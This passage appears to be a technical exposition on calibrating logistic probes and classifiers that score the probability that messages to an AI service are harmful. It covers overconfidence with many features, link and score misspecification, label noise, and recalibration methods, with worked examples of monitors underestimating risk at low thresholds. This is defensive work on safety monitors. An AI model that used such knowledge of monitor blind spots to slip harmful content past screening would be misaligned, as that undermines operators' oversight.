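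Their simulated model was overconfident at all levels even with 2,000 examples for 100 features, which many analysts would consider ample data. For a true weight vector of length 1, their approximation for small d/n implies that a predicted probability of 90% corresponds to a true frequency of about 83%. A check of mean calibration would not detect this, because the errors above and below one half cancel.

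Classical theory keeps the number of features, d, fixed while the number of examples, n, grows, and predicts that errors toward overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. When d is not negligible compared with n, the errors are consistently biased toward overconfidence.

Bai and colleagues also tested the result on real images, whose features are not Gaussian. They fitted a logistic model to 25,000 images from five classes, with 3,072 features per image. They then drew new labels at random from that model's probabilities, so that a logistic model would be correct by construction, and fitted a second model to the new labels. The second model was even more overconfident than the first.

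### The angle between fitted and true weights

The fitted and true weights are vectors in d dimensions. Each fitted weight has a random error with variance proportional to 1/n, so the squared length of the total error is proportional to d/n. Only one of the d directions runs along the true vector, so nearly all of the error is perpendicular to it and tilts the fitted vector away. In the simulation with 2,000 examples, the same approximation gives a tilt of about 25 degrees.

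A tilted monitor scores an input by how far it lies along the fitted weights, which point in the wrong direction. The true probability also depends on a part of the input at right angles to those weights, and that part does not affect the monitor's score.

A probit example shows how this affects a probability. A probit model replaces the logistic sigmoid with Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which makes the averages easy to compute. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, both weight vectors have length 2 and lie 30 degrees apart, and the monitor reports 95%.

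1. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, the monitor's score is 1.645. Its weights have length 2, so the input lies 1.645 / 2 = 0.822 along the fitted direction.
2. The true score is 2 × (cos 30° × 0.822 + sin 30° × Z), or about 1.42 + Z. Here Z is the part of the input that the monitor ignores, and it has a standard normal distribution.
3. The true frequency is the average of Φ(1.42 + Z) over Z. This equals the chance that a second standard normal variable falls below 1.42 + Z. The difference between the two variables has a standard deviation of √2, so the answer is Φ(1.42 / √2) = Φ(1.007), or about 84%.

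The tilt lowers the average true score from 1.645 to 1.42, which by itself would lower the probability from 95% to 92%. The spread in Z lowers it by another eight points because Φ flattens as it approaches 1, so messages with a true score above 1.42 gain less probability than messages below it lose.

The same steps give the true frequency at other levels.

| Monitor's probability | True frequency |
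|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

The first row is the most worrying for an operator who clears messages with a low reported probability of harm, because messages at 0.01 are about eight times as likely to be harmful as the monitor reports.

The fitted weight vector in this example is as long as the true one, which is too long because it points 30 degrees away from the true direction. If we shorten it to 1.22 without changing its direction, the message at 95% gets a score of 0.822 × 1.22, or about 1.0, and the monitor reports the correct 84%. The ranking of messages does not change. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, derive a similar rule for a logistic model when the two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Under their rule, the monitor is calibrated when the length of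 its weight vector equals the true length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In both models, the further the weights point from the true direction, the shorter they must be.

Unpenalised fits err the other way, toward overconfidence. Any error perpendicular to the true weights makes the fitted weight vector longer, and the fit also tends to exaggerate the component along the true weights. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) reports that such fits seriously overestimate effect sizes and may therefore predict that an outcome is almost certain.

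Overconfidence is the usual result, but it isn't universal. Bai and colleagues prove that it occurs at every level above one half, given enough data per feature, for any smooth, symmetric link that keeps flattening above one half, as the sigmoid does. They also construct a link that steepens at first,

½ + (z − sin z) / (4π) for z between −2π and 2π,

with values of 0 below that range and 1 above it. When this curve generates the labels and the fitted model uses the same curve, the model is underconfident, but only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. No link of this kind can produce underconfidence at every level, because a curve that can't exceed 1 has to flatten somewhere.

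### Probes have many weights

Probes trained on language models often have far more weights per example than the simulation, which had 100 weights and 2,000 examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on between 32 and a million labelled examples. On a model with 7 billion parameters, their simpler probe reads one layer at the last token and has 3,584 weights, and their larger probe reads every layer and has 100,352. Matching the simulation's 20 examples per weight would take about 72,000 labels for the simpler probe and about two million for the larger one.

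Without a penalty, correlations between activations do not reduce these numbers. An unpenalised fit gives the same probabilities after any invertible linear transformation of the features, so all d dimensions count.

Overconfidence becomes much worse when there are so few training examples that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every harmful example a positive score and every harmless one a negative score. Doubling those weights, however large they already are, moves every training probability closer to its label and lowers the loss, so there is no best fit. The weights grow for as long as training continues, and the probabilities approach 0 or 1. How extreme the reported probabilities are therefore depends on when the developers stop training.

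Data can be separable even when the labels are random. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes a classical result for labels assigned by coin flips. In large problems, the data are almost always separable if d/n, the ratio of weights to examples, is above 1/2, and almost never if it is below. A probe with 3,584 weights could therefore perfectly separate up to about 7,000 randomly labeled examples.

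Candès and Sur computed the threshold for Gaussian inputs in general. The threshold falls when one class is rarer. At a 90/10 split with uninformative features it is 0.255, so the same probe could separate about 14,000 examples. It also falls as the features become more informative, and approaches zero when they almost fully determine the label. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to many other models with two outcomes and to a wider family of input distributions.

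A probe may separate its training data perfectly because the activations determine whether a prompt is harmful, in which case probabilities near 0 and 1 are correct. It may also do so because it has enough weights to fit any labels. Wu and Wei's results on a task about true and false statements illustrate this second possibility. With few labels, their larger probe ranked new examples hardly better than chance on models of every size. An unpenalised logistic fit with 100,352 weights could separate 32 training examples whatever their labels, and would then give most new examples probabilities near 0 or 1.

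The few intermediate probabilities from such a fit are unreliable. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) shows that with separable data, a stated 75% corresponds to a true frequency of about 50%. When the weights are very large, only inputs almost exactly on the boundary between the classes get probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the evidence there favors neither class.

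### What regularisation repairs

Developers usually keep the weights from growing without bound by adding a penalty to the average loss, most often (λ/2) × (the sum of the squared weights), where they choose the strength λ. Any λ above zero makes the best weights finite, even when the data are separable.

The penalty changes the score equations. If it leaves the offset alone, as Wu and Wei's does, the average training probability still equals the fraction of harmful examples. But the equation for each feature becomes

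Σ (y_i − p_i)·z_ij = nλ·w_j.

If we multiply each of these equations by w_j and add them up, the right-hand side is positive. The labels therefore rise more steeply with the scores than the predicted probabilities do, so the probe's probabilities are too moderate on its own training data, with a calibration slope above 1. On new data, this moderation counteracts the overconfidence, but too strong a penalty overcorrects. Clarté and colleagues find that the model goes from overconfident at small λ to underconfident at large λ.

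An intermediate λ can thus give the weights the right length. But λ also affects their direction, and the value that gives the best direction may leave the length wrong. Bai and colleagues note that the best λ for accuracy may differ from the best λ for calibration.

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration here because it hardly depends on the length of the weights. In one case studied by Clarté and colleagues, with ten training examples per feature, the unpenalised model was clearly overconfident even though it misclassified 17.4% of test inputs, compared with 17.3% for the best possible method on the same training data. Wu and Wei tried eight penalty strengths for their simpler probe, but they report its performance only as AUROC, which does not depend on the length of the weights at all.

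Log loss is a better criterion for choosing λ because, unlike classification error, it depends on the length of the weights. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ that minimized classification error with the λ that minimized log loss. Test performance was nearly the same, but in most settings the λ chosen by log loss made the monitor much less overconfident. With more data and noisier labels, it made the monitor more overconfident instead. Choosing λ by log loss also did not necessarily improve the estimates for individual inputs, because inputs that received the same probability from the monitor differed more in the probability that the best possible method gave them.

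Even choosing λ by log loss is a compromise, because the same λ affects both ranking and calibration. Berta and colleagues calculated this for a model of two Gaussian clouds, with half as many features as examples and a best possible error rate of 10%. The λ with the lowest log loss was optimal for neither ranking nor calibration. Choosing λ only for how well the scores separate the classes, then rescaling the weights, lowered log loss by 2%, and by up to 25% in other settings.

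The correction requires held-out labelled examples, which the developers did not use for training. Platt scaling uses them to fit a new slope and offset for the scores. For probit data, Li and Sur (2025) prove in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* that this removes the error once the held-out set is large enough.

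## What goes wrong when the link function or the score is misspecified?

Adding labels reduces the overconfidence described in the last section, but it does not correct an error in the form of the model. A logistic monitor models the log-odds of harm as a weighted sum of activations. If the true log-odds do not have that form, no number of labels will make all the monitor's probabilities correct.

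The assumption that the chance of harm is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the activations can fail in two ways. In a link error, the chance of harm rises with some weighted sum, but along a different curve from the sigmoid. In a score error, no weighted sum ranks the messages correctly by risk, so no rising curve can turn such a sum into correct probabilities. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) draws this distinction and notes that isotonic regression can repair a link error but not a score error.

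### The closest sigmoid

Suppose that one weighted sum of the activations carries all the information about harm, and that this raw score takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, each equally common. The true rates of harm at these scores are 5%, 10% and 60%. The log-odds of harm therefore rise by 0.75 from the first score to the second and by 2.60 from the second to the third. In a logistic model, the log-odds must rise by the same amount in both steps. The best-fitting logistic model has log-odds of −1.71 + 2.01 × (raw score), which gives these probabilities.

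| Raw score | True rate | Monitor's probability | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.024 | −2.6 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.153 | +5.3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.574 | −2.6 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The errors cancel in both score equations, so the monitor's average predicted probability matches the overall event rate, and its calibration intercept is 0 and its slope is 1. Yet at the lowest score, its predicted probability is less than half the true rate.

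With more labels, the monitor would only estimate these same wrong probabilities more precisely. As the sample grows, a misspecified maximum-likelihood fit converges to the member of the model family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this general result and refer to a 1982 paper by the econometrician Halbert White for the exact conditions. For a monitor, this divergence is the calibration term of log loss from the section on measurement, computed for each input and averaged, so minimising log loss in training also minimises the divergence.

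The closest model may still be far off at scores that matter. In the three-score example, the average divergence is 0.008, which raises the log loss by only 2% above the best possible value. A developer who watched only the log loss would hardly notice that the monitor reports half the true risk for a third of its messages.

The closest model also depends on how common each input is. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show this for straight lines fitted to a curved relation. The best line's slope is close to the curve's slope where most inputs lie, so the line gets steeper if most inputs move to a steeper part of the curve. If the model is correct, the same line is best wherever the inputs lie.

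Deployment traffic usually has a different mix of scores from the training data. Suppose 90% of deployed messages have a raw score of −1, 8% have 0 and 2% have 1, with the true rate at each score unchanged. The monitor then predicts that 4.5% of traffic is harmful, when 6.5% is. Its average prediction was exactly right in training because its underestimates at the two ends balanced its overestimate in the middle. In deployment, most messages fall at the low end, so the underestimates outweigh the overestimate.

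This error can also lead to wrong decisions. Of 10,000 messages in deployment, 9,000 have the lowest score. The monitor's probabilities imply that about 210 of these are harmful, but 450 are. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 24, the monitor should block a message when its probability of harm is above 0.04. The monitor's probability for these messages is below that, so it lets all 9,000 through, for a total loss of 10,800. Blocking them all would have given a loss of 8,550.

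Retraining the same logistic model on labelled deployment traffic would only move the error. The closest sigmoid for the new mix gives 0.047, 0.170 and 0.460. It is nearly right at the lowest score, where most of the traffic is, and 14 points too low at the highest. The weight on the raw score also falls from 2.01 to 1.43. An operator comparing the two fits might conclude that the score had become a weaker sign of harm, although the true rate is unchanged at every score. Berk and colleagues warn of the same mistake when comparing groups of people. If income depends on education along the same curve for men and women, straight lines fitted to each group can have different slopes just because the groups differ in education.

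Even getting the average predicted probability right on the training data depends on combining the sigmoid with cross-entropy loss. *Covariate adjustment in randomised trials* (2021) describes a hypothetical trial in which a treatment lowers risk for half the patients and raises it for the other half, with no effect overall. A logistic model that ignores this difference still estimates an effect of zero. The same model with a straight line instead of the sigmoid wrongly estimates that the treatment reduces risk by 2.8%. A developer who replaces the sigmoid with a better curve may therefore improve the probabilities at particular scores but lose the guarantee about the average.

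### When the ranking survives

Using the wrong link does not necessarily damage the ranking. In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), Li and Duan proved that, under three conditions, a fit with the wrong link can still recover the true weights up to a constant factor. The true curve can have any shape, as long as the label depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum.

1. The loss for each example is a convex function of the score. Cross-entropy loss is.
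2. The expected loss has a minimum at finite weights. This fails if the two classes are perfectly separable.
3. Among inputs with the same true score, the average of any other weighted sum is a linear function of that score. Normal distributions meet this condition, as do other elliptically symmetric ones.

For a logistic fit to a rising curve, the constant is positive because the score equations make the fitted probabilities vary with the true score in the same direction as the labels do. With enough labels, the monitor therefore ranks messages as well as the true score does, but its probabilities can be wrong across the whole range of scores.

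*Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (Chang, 2014) gives a formula for the constant when the inputs are normal and the curves are symmetric. If the true curve is a probit and its score has a standard normal distribution, a logistic fit multiplies the weights by about 1.70.

*Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* (2023) explains that changing the link changes the scale on which the score is measured, so the weights have to change too. Multiplying every weight by 1.70 therefore does not by itself show a large bias, although Czado and Santner reported in 1992 that a wrong link biases the estimated weights however large the sample. For a monitor, it is more useful to compare probabilities than weights.

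The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, A and B, and harm depends only on how many of them a message has. The harm rate is 5% with neither, 10% with one and 60% with both, so the true weights are equal. Of all messages, 40% have neither feature, 10% have only A, 40% only B and 10% both. The condition fails here because it requires half of the messages with exactly one feature to have A, and only a fifth do.

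The closest logistic model gives A a weight of 2.04 and B a weight of 1.54. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.185 to messages with only A and 0.121 to messages with only B, although 10% of the messages in each group are harmful. If messages with only B were slightly riskier than messages with only A, the monitor would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

Developers often build training sets in ways that make the condition less plausible. *Convergence guarantee for the sparse monotone single index model* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2021) considers data in which researchers add extra positive examples to a random sample. The combined sample is a mixture, and its inputs are generally not symmetric even if the population's are. A developer who fills half a training set with harmful prompts creates the same kind of mixture. The ranking may still be good, but Li and Duan's theorem no longer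 guarantees it.

### Where the curve matters

The usual alternatives to the sigmoid are close to it in the middle of the scale. Gündüz and Fokoué (2015), in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions*, show that the probit curve from the last section nearly matches the sigmoid when the probit's input is the score multiplied by √(π/8), or about 0.63. In their diabetes model with seven inputs, five of the probit weights were between 0.57 and 0.61 times the corresponding logistic weights.

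They conclude that the two links are equivalent for prediction, but they mean prediction at a threshold of 0.5. Both curves pass through 0.5 at a score of zero, so both links put the same messages on each side of that threshold. Their plots show that the curves differ in the part of the scale used by a monitor that blocks at 0.01.

Two other curves differ more from the logistic. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−e^u), leaves zero slowly and approaches one quickly. It would apply if harmful passages occurred at random, averaging e^u per conversation, and a single one made the conversation count as harmful. The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(u)/π, approaches both zero and one very slowly. The table shows the true rate of harm under each curve when a logistic monitor reports a given probability. The monitor's curve is set to match the true curve in height and slope where the probability is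 0.5.

| Monitor's probability | True rate, probit | True rate, complementary log-log | True rate, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000008 | 0.005 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.132 | 0.167 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.916 | 0.966 | 0.833 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | above 0.999 | 0.914 |

When the monitor reports 0.01, the true rate could be a fifth of that or more than eight times as high. If the true curve is a probit, the operator blocks harmless messages. If it is one of the other two, the monitor lets through messages that should have been blocked. Data from the middle of the scale do little to show which case applies.

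Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, found in simulations that logistic estimates of how much an input affects the outcome hold up even when the assumed link function is badly wrong. This is only weak reassurance about a monitor's threshold near 0.01. Economists often want such effects averaged over a population, most of which may lie in the middle of the link's curve, but a monitor's operator needs the probability at the threshold itself.

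### Label noise as a link error

Labelling mistakes can create a link error even when the true relation is exactly logistic. Let ρ₀ be the chance that a reviewer marks a harmless message as harmful, and ρ₁ the chance that a reviewer marks a harmful message as harmless. If g is the true probability of harm, then the probability of a "harmful" label is

ρ₀(1 − g) + (1 − ρ₁)g.

This curve has a floor at ρ₀ and a ceiling at 1 − ρ₁. As Dai and colleagues point out, it still rises with the true score if the two error rates add up to less than 1. They assume that a reviewer's chance of error depends only on whether the message is truly harmful. Reviewers probably make more mistakes on borderline messages, which would produce a different curve.

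Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 2% of harmless messages as harmful and miss 10% of harmful ones. Suppose also that the messages fall into three equally common groups, with true log-odds of being harmful of −6, 0 and 6.

| True rate of harm | Share labelled harmful | Logistic fit to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.418 |
| 0.9975 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

The sigmoid has no floor above 0 or ceiling below 1, so fitting it to the labels flattens the whole curve. The fitted weight is 0.46 times the true weight. For the safest group, the predicted probability is almost twice the rate of harm in the labels and about 17 times the true rate.

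A flexible curve could fit the labels perfectly, but it would still report 0.022 for a group in which one message in 400 is harmful. A test against labels from the same reviewers would find that monitor perfectly calibrated. If the operator knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for g:

g = (q − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

where q is the share labelled harmful. This correction is fragile at low probabilities. If the operator believes that ρ₀ is 1.5% when it is really 2%, the estimate for the safest group is 0.008, more than three times too high.

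A related problem arises when developers have confirmed attacks but no confirmed harmless messages, and treat unlabelled traffic as harmless. Dai and colleagues show that the chance of a "harmful" label again rises with the true score, but along a different curve. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and the training set has as many confirmed attacks as unlabelled messages. The odds of a "harmful" label are then 100 times g, the probability that the message is harmful. A monitor that fits these labels perfectly reports a probability of 0.91 for a message that has a 10% chance of being harmful.

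### When no single score is enough

It is not always obvious whether an error lies in the link or the score. In the first section's example, a message was likely to be harmful only if it both mentioned a dangerous chemical and asked for instructions. No logistic model fits this example, but the error is in the link. The probability of harm depends only on how many of the two features are present, so a score that counts them contains all the information, and a link function that stays flat and then jumps would give the right probabilities.

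A score error arises when a feature raises the risk of some messages and lowers the risk of others. Suppose a service receives requests about weapons and requests to describe violence, and users present some of each as fiction. The fiction is often a disguise in the weapons requests but is usually genuine in the violence requests. The four kinds of request are equally common and have these invented rates of harm.

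| Request | True rate | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, fictional | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Violence, not fictional | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Weapons, fictional | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Weapons, not fictional | 0.20 | 0.41 |

A model with one weight for topic and one for fiction applies the same fiction weight to both topics. The fitted fiction weight is small and negative, because fiction lowers the log-odds of harm for violence by more than it raises them for weapons. The monitor therefore gives its highest probability to plain questions about weapons, which are harmful only a third as often as fictional questions about weapons.

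Recalibration cannot restore the correct order. Isotonic regression would leave the first group at 0.05 and assign 0.43 to the other three. The monitor would then be calibrated, but it would give the same probability to groups with true rates of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60.

Developers have to change the score to repair a score error. In this example, adding a third feature that marks fictional requests about weapons would be enough. When nobody knows which combinations matter, *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* suggests more flexible models such as kernel logistic regression, which can learn curved boundaries between the classes. The more elaborate probes that Kramár and colleagues tried also change the score, whereas fitting a new curve to the score does not. More flexible models usually need more labels to avoid the overconfidence described in the last section.

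A missing input does not necessarily make a monitor miscalibrated. Suppose the probability of harm follows the probit curve Φ(z₁ + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal inputs, but the monitor reads only z₁. Averaging over z₂ gives a true rate of Φ(z₁/√2) for each z₁. This is still a probit curve, with a weight of about 0.71 on z₁ instead of 1, so a probit monitor using z₁ alone can be perfectly calibrated. It discriminates less well because it lacks z₂. If the missing input is correlated with the inputs the monitor reads, the weights on those inputs absorb part of its effect, as Chang shows for normal inputs.

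### Testing for a wrong link

Pregibon (1980), in *Goodness of Link Tests for Generalized Linear Models*, proposed testing for link errors by embedding the assumed link in a larger family of curves and checking whether another member fits the data better. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016) sets out the steps for a logistic model. The developer fits the model, computes a new variable from the fitted scores, and refits the model with that variable as an extra input. If the sigmoid is correct, the new variable's true coefficient is zero.

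Stukel's generalised logistic model lets the two halves of the curve bend separately. In the form given by *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), the true log-odds are

s + α₁s² when s is above zero, and s + α₂s² when s is zero or below.

The sigmoid corresponds to α₁ = α₂ = 0. When α₂ is positive, a logistic monitor underestimates the risk of low-scoring messages, so α₂ is the more important coefficient for an operator who clears messages below a low threshold.

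These tests need many labels when the curves differ mainly in the tails. For a test aimed at exactly the right alternative, a standard approximation for the number of labels needed to detect an error 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is 3.9 divided by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the three-score example, the divergence is 0.0083, so about 470 labels are enough. If the developer fits and tests on the deployment mix instead, the test needs about 1,600 labels, because few messages have the scores at which the fit is worst. If the true curve is a probit and the true scores have a standard normal distribution, the divergence is only about 0.00027, and the test needs roughly 15,000 labels.

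Published simulations also find low power. Schumann (2026), in *The Panel Information Matrix Test*, studied panel data, in which researchers observe the same individuals repeatedly. His test builds on an idea of White's. In a correct model, two ways of estimating the precision of the weights agree, and a large gap between them indicates misspecification. For a logistic model with one input z, the test in its basic form checks whether

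(y − p)(1 − 2p)z²

averages to zero.

Schumann generated outcomes from a probit curve and fitted a logistic model. With 1,000 individuals, the versions of the test with correct false-alarm rates typically rejected the logistic model in only about 10% to 16% of runs, compared with about 5% for a correct model. Going from 10 to 50 observations per individual barely raised the rejection rate. When he instead left out an interaction between two inputs, which is a score error, the same versions rejected the model in 73% to 80% of runs with 1,000 individuals and 15 observations each. His setting is very different from activation probes, and the rates depend on the size of the errors he chose. But his explanation for the low rejection rates in the probit case, that a probit curve differs only subtly from a logistic one, applies to probes too.

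*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a procedure for identifying which part of a logistic risk model is wrong. For one link error, full success meant flagging the intercept, slope and shape of the link together, which the procedure did in 9% of runs with 1,000 cases and 36% with 16,000. For an error in how the model used an input, it succeeded in 63% of runs with 1,000 cases and in all runs with 16,000. A different link error, checked on the data used for fitting, was easier to find. The procedure flagged the shape of the link in 66% of datasets with 1,000 cases.

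A test that does not reject the assumed link is therefore poor evidence that a monitor's probabilities near 0.01 are right. A rejection can also mislead, because a test with a million labels may detect a departure too small to affect any decision. In both cases, the operator learns more from labelling messages with scores near the threshold.

Developers can also estimate the curve instead of assuming it. Koenker and Yoon, in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, propose one family of links with a single parameter for tail weight and another with two parameters, for skewness and tail weight. Weisberg and Welsh (1994), in *Adapting for the Missing Link*, estimate the curve without assuming a parametric family. They start with the direction of the weights from an ordinary logistic fit, smooth the labels along that direction to estimate the curve, use the curve to re-estimate the direction,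 and repeat.

Dai and colleagues assume only that the link function rises and doesn't jump, and they estimate it together with the weights. Assuming so little makes learning slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels.

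## Can recalibration on held-out data repair the probabilities?

Recalibration fits a new map from the monitor's score to a probability without changing the monitor. It requires a calibration set of labelled messages that the developers did not use for training. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) points out that if a monitor separates its training examples perfectly, a map fitted to those examples is a step from 0 to 1. Recalibration methods differ mainly in the maps they allow, and each can remove only certain errors. Below, s is the monitor's score, p is its original probability and q is the recalibrated probability.

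### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T, the temperature:

q = σ(s / T).

The operator picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Temperature scaling corrects a weight vector that has a useful direction but the wrong length. For the monitor with tripled log-odds, T = 3 restores the original probabilities exactly. But temperature scaling can't change a probability of 0.5, so it can't repair a monitor whose odds are all five times too high.

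Platt scaling adds an offset:

q = σ(a·s + c).

Platt scaling fits the same regression that the section on measurement uses to measure the calibration slope, but the operator then replaces the monitor's probabilities with the fitted ones. An offset of −log 5 corrects the monitor whose odds are five times too high. John Platt proposed the method for support vector machines, whose raw scores are not log-odds. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that the fitted curve has exactly the right shape if the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow normal distributions with equal variance. The slope a is then the distance between the two means divided by that variance.

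Platt did not fit the curve to labels of 0 and 1. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give his targets. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless messages in the calibration set, the target is

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a harmful message and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a harmless one.

For 10 harmful and 990 harmless messages, Platt's targets are 0.917 and 0.001 instead of 1 and 0. They matter most when the calibration set is small and separable, because the fitted slope would then grow without limit with labels of 0 and 1 but stays finite with Platt's targets. As the calibration set grows, the targets approach 1 and 0.

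Platt scaling can miscalibrate a calibrated monitor if the operator fits it to the monitor's probabilities instead of its log-odds, as Kull and colleagues warn. This happens because no choice of a and c makes σ(a·p + c) equal to p for every p. Fitting this version to the 1,000 messages in the first section's table changes 0.01 to 0.019, 0.10 to 0.037, 0.50 to 0.46 and 0.90 to 0.95. The group at 0.10 now appears to carry about a third of its real risk. Platt scaling fitted to the log-odds would have left all four values unchanged.

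### Why Platt scaling leaves a wrong link in place

Platt scaling can't correct the link error of a logistic monitor trained on ample data without a penalty, because the monitor already satisfies the equations that Platt scaling solves.

With ordinary labels, Platt scaling minimises

Σ [log(1 + e^(a·s_i + c)) − y_i·(a·s_i + c)].

Setting the derivatives with respect to c and a to zero gives two equations:

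Σ (q_i − y_i) = 0 and Σ (q_i − y_i)·s_i = 0.

Training the monitor already made Σ (p_i − y_i) zero, and did the same for Σ (p_i − y_i)·z_ij for every feature j. Multiply each feature's equation by its weight w_j, add them up, and add b times the first equation. Since s_i = w·z_i + b, the result is

Σ (p_i − y_i)·s_i = 0.

Setting a = 1 and c = 0, which leaves the monitor's probabilities unchanged, therefore solves both of Platt's equations. Lin and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly convex unless all the scores are equal, so there is no other solution.

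The argument is exact for the training data. With many training examples per weight, the same sums are close to zero, relative to sample size, on new messages from the same distribution. Platt scaling fitted on a held-out calibration set therefore has a slope near 1 and an offset near 0. In the three-score example, it returns 0.024 for the messages whose true rate is 0.05, no matter how many labels the operator buys.

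Platt scaling helps when the sums are not zero on new data. A probe trained on too few examples per weight has a slope below 1 on held-out data, and a heavily penalised probe has a slope above 1. Platt scaling corrects both, along with any overall error in the odds. It therefore corrects errors from limited training data better than errors from the wrong curve.

### Maps with more freedom

Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

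log(q / (1 − q)) = c + a·log p − b·log(1 − p), with a and b at least zero.

An operator can fit beta calibration by logistic regression on the inputs log p and −log(1 − p), with coefficients a and b and intercept c. If one coefficient is negative, the operator drops that input and fits again. The term log(1 − p) is almost zero near p = 0, so a controls the curve there, while b controls it near p = 1. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves every probability unchanged.

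In the three-score example, fitting beta calibration gives a = 0.13 and b = 3.5, which recovers all three true rates. The small a flattens the curve at the low end, where the true rate hardly rises, and the large b steepens it at the high end. The fit is exact because three parameters can match three rates. With more scores, a beta curve would usually only approximate the true rates.

Histogram binning assumes no particular shape for the relationship between score and probability. The operator sorts the calibration set by score, divides it into bins and reports the fraction of harmful messages in each bin as the probability. Bins of equal count work badly when harm is rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and there are ten equal bins, the top bin holds 100 of every 1,000 messages, and on average at most one of those is harmful. The recalibrated monitor can't output more than about 0.01,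 even if nearly all the messages with the highest scores are harmful. Narrower bins at the top avoid this, but each needs enough labeled messages.

The CORP reliability diagrams use isotonic regression. Its algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, merges neighbouring blocks until the fraction of harmful messages rises from each block to the next. The resulting curve has the smallest sum of squared errors among all curves that never fall as the score rises.

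Suppose the operator labels 100 messages at each of the three scores and finds 5, 10 and 60 harmful. The harmful fraction rises with the score, so the algorithm returns 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. If the operator had instead, by chance, found 9 and 7 harmful messages at the two lower scores, the algorithm would merge those two groups and assign 0.08 to both.

With unlimited labels from the same distribution, the methods give these results in the three-score example.

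| Method | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Original monitor | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.574 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.574 |
| Platt scaling | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.574 |
| Beta calibration | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Binning, one bin per score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Kull and colleagues compared beta, isotonic and logistic calibration on 41 public datasets. For logistic regression models, beta calibration had significantly lower log loss than both alternatives. However, their logistic calibration took probabilities as input, so the comparison probably overstates beta calibration's advantage over Platt scaling applied to log-odds.

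None of these methods repairs a score error like the one in the last section's example of fictional requests.

### When Platt scaling is the best possible map

Sometimes a slope and an offset are all that a monitor needs. Li and Sur study a monitor whose fitted weights lie at an angle θ to the true ones, because it has too few training examples per feature. They assume that inputs are Gaussian with a known covariance and that harm depends on one weighted sum of them through a link g. They standardise the true score to have a variance of 1, so g also absorbs the length of the true weights. Let u be the monitor's score, without its offset, divided by its standard deviation. Their angular predictor is

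q = average over Z of g(cos θ · u + sin θ · Z),

where Z is standard normal noise. This is the calculation that lowered 95% to 84% in the earlier probit example, where θ was 30 degrees. Z stands for the part of the input that affects harm but not the monitor's score. If θ is zero, the formula gives g(u). If θ is 90 degrees, the score carries no information, and every message gets the base rate.

This predictor has two proven properties in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. It is calibrated, and no other function of the monitor's score comes closer to the true probabilities on average, whether distance is measured by squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence or any other Bregman divergence.

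The angular predictor needs few held-out labels, because a formula uses the training data and the covariance to estimate the size of the angle between the fitted and true weights. The labels are needed only to determine whether the fitted weights point towards the true ones or away from them. But the operator has to know the curve g, because the method corrects for the angle and not for a wrong choice of g.

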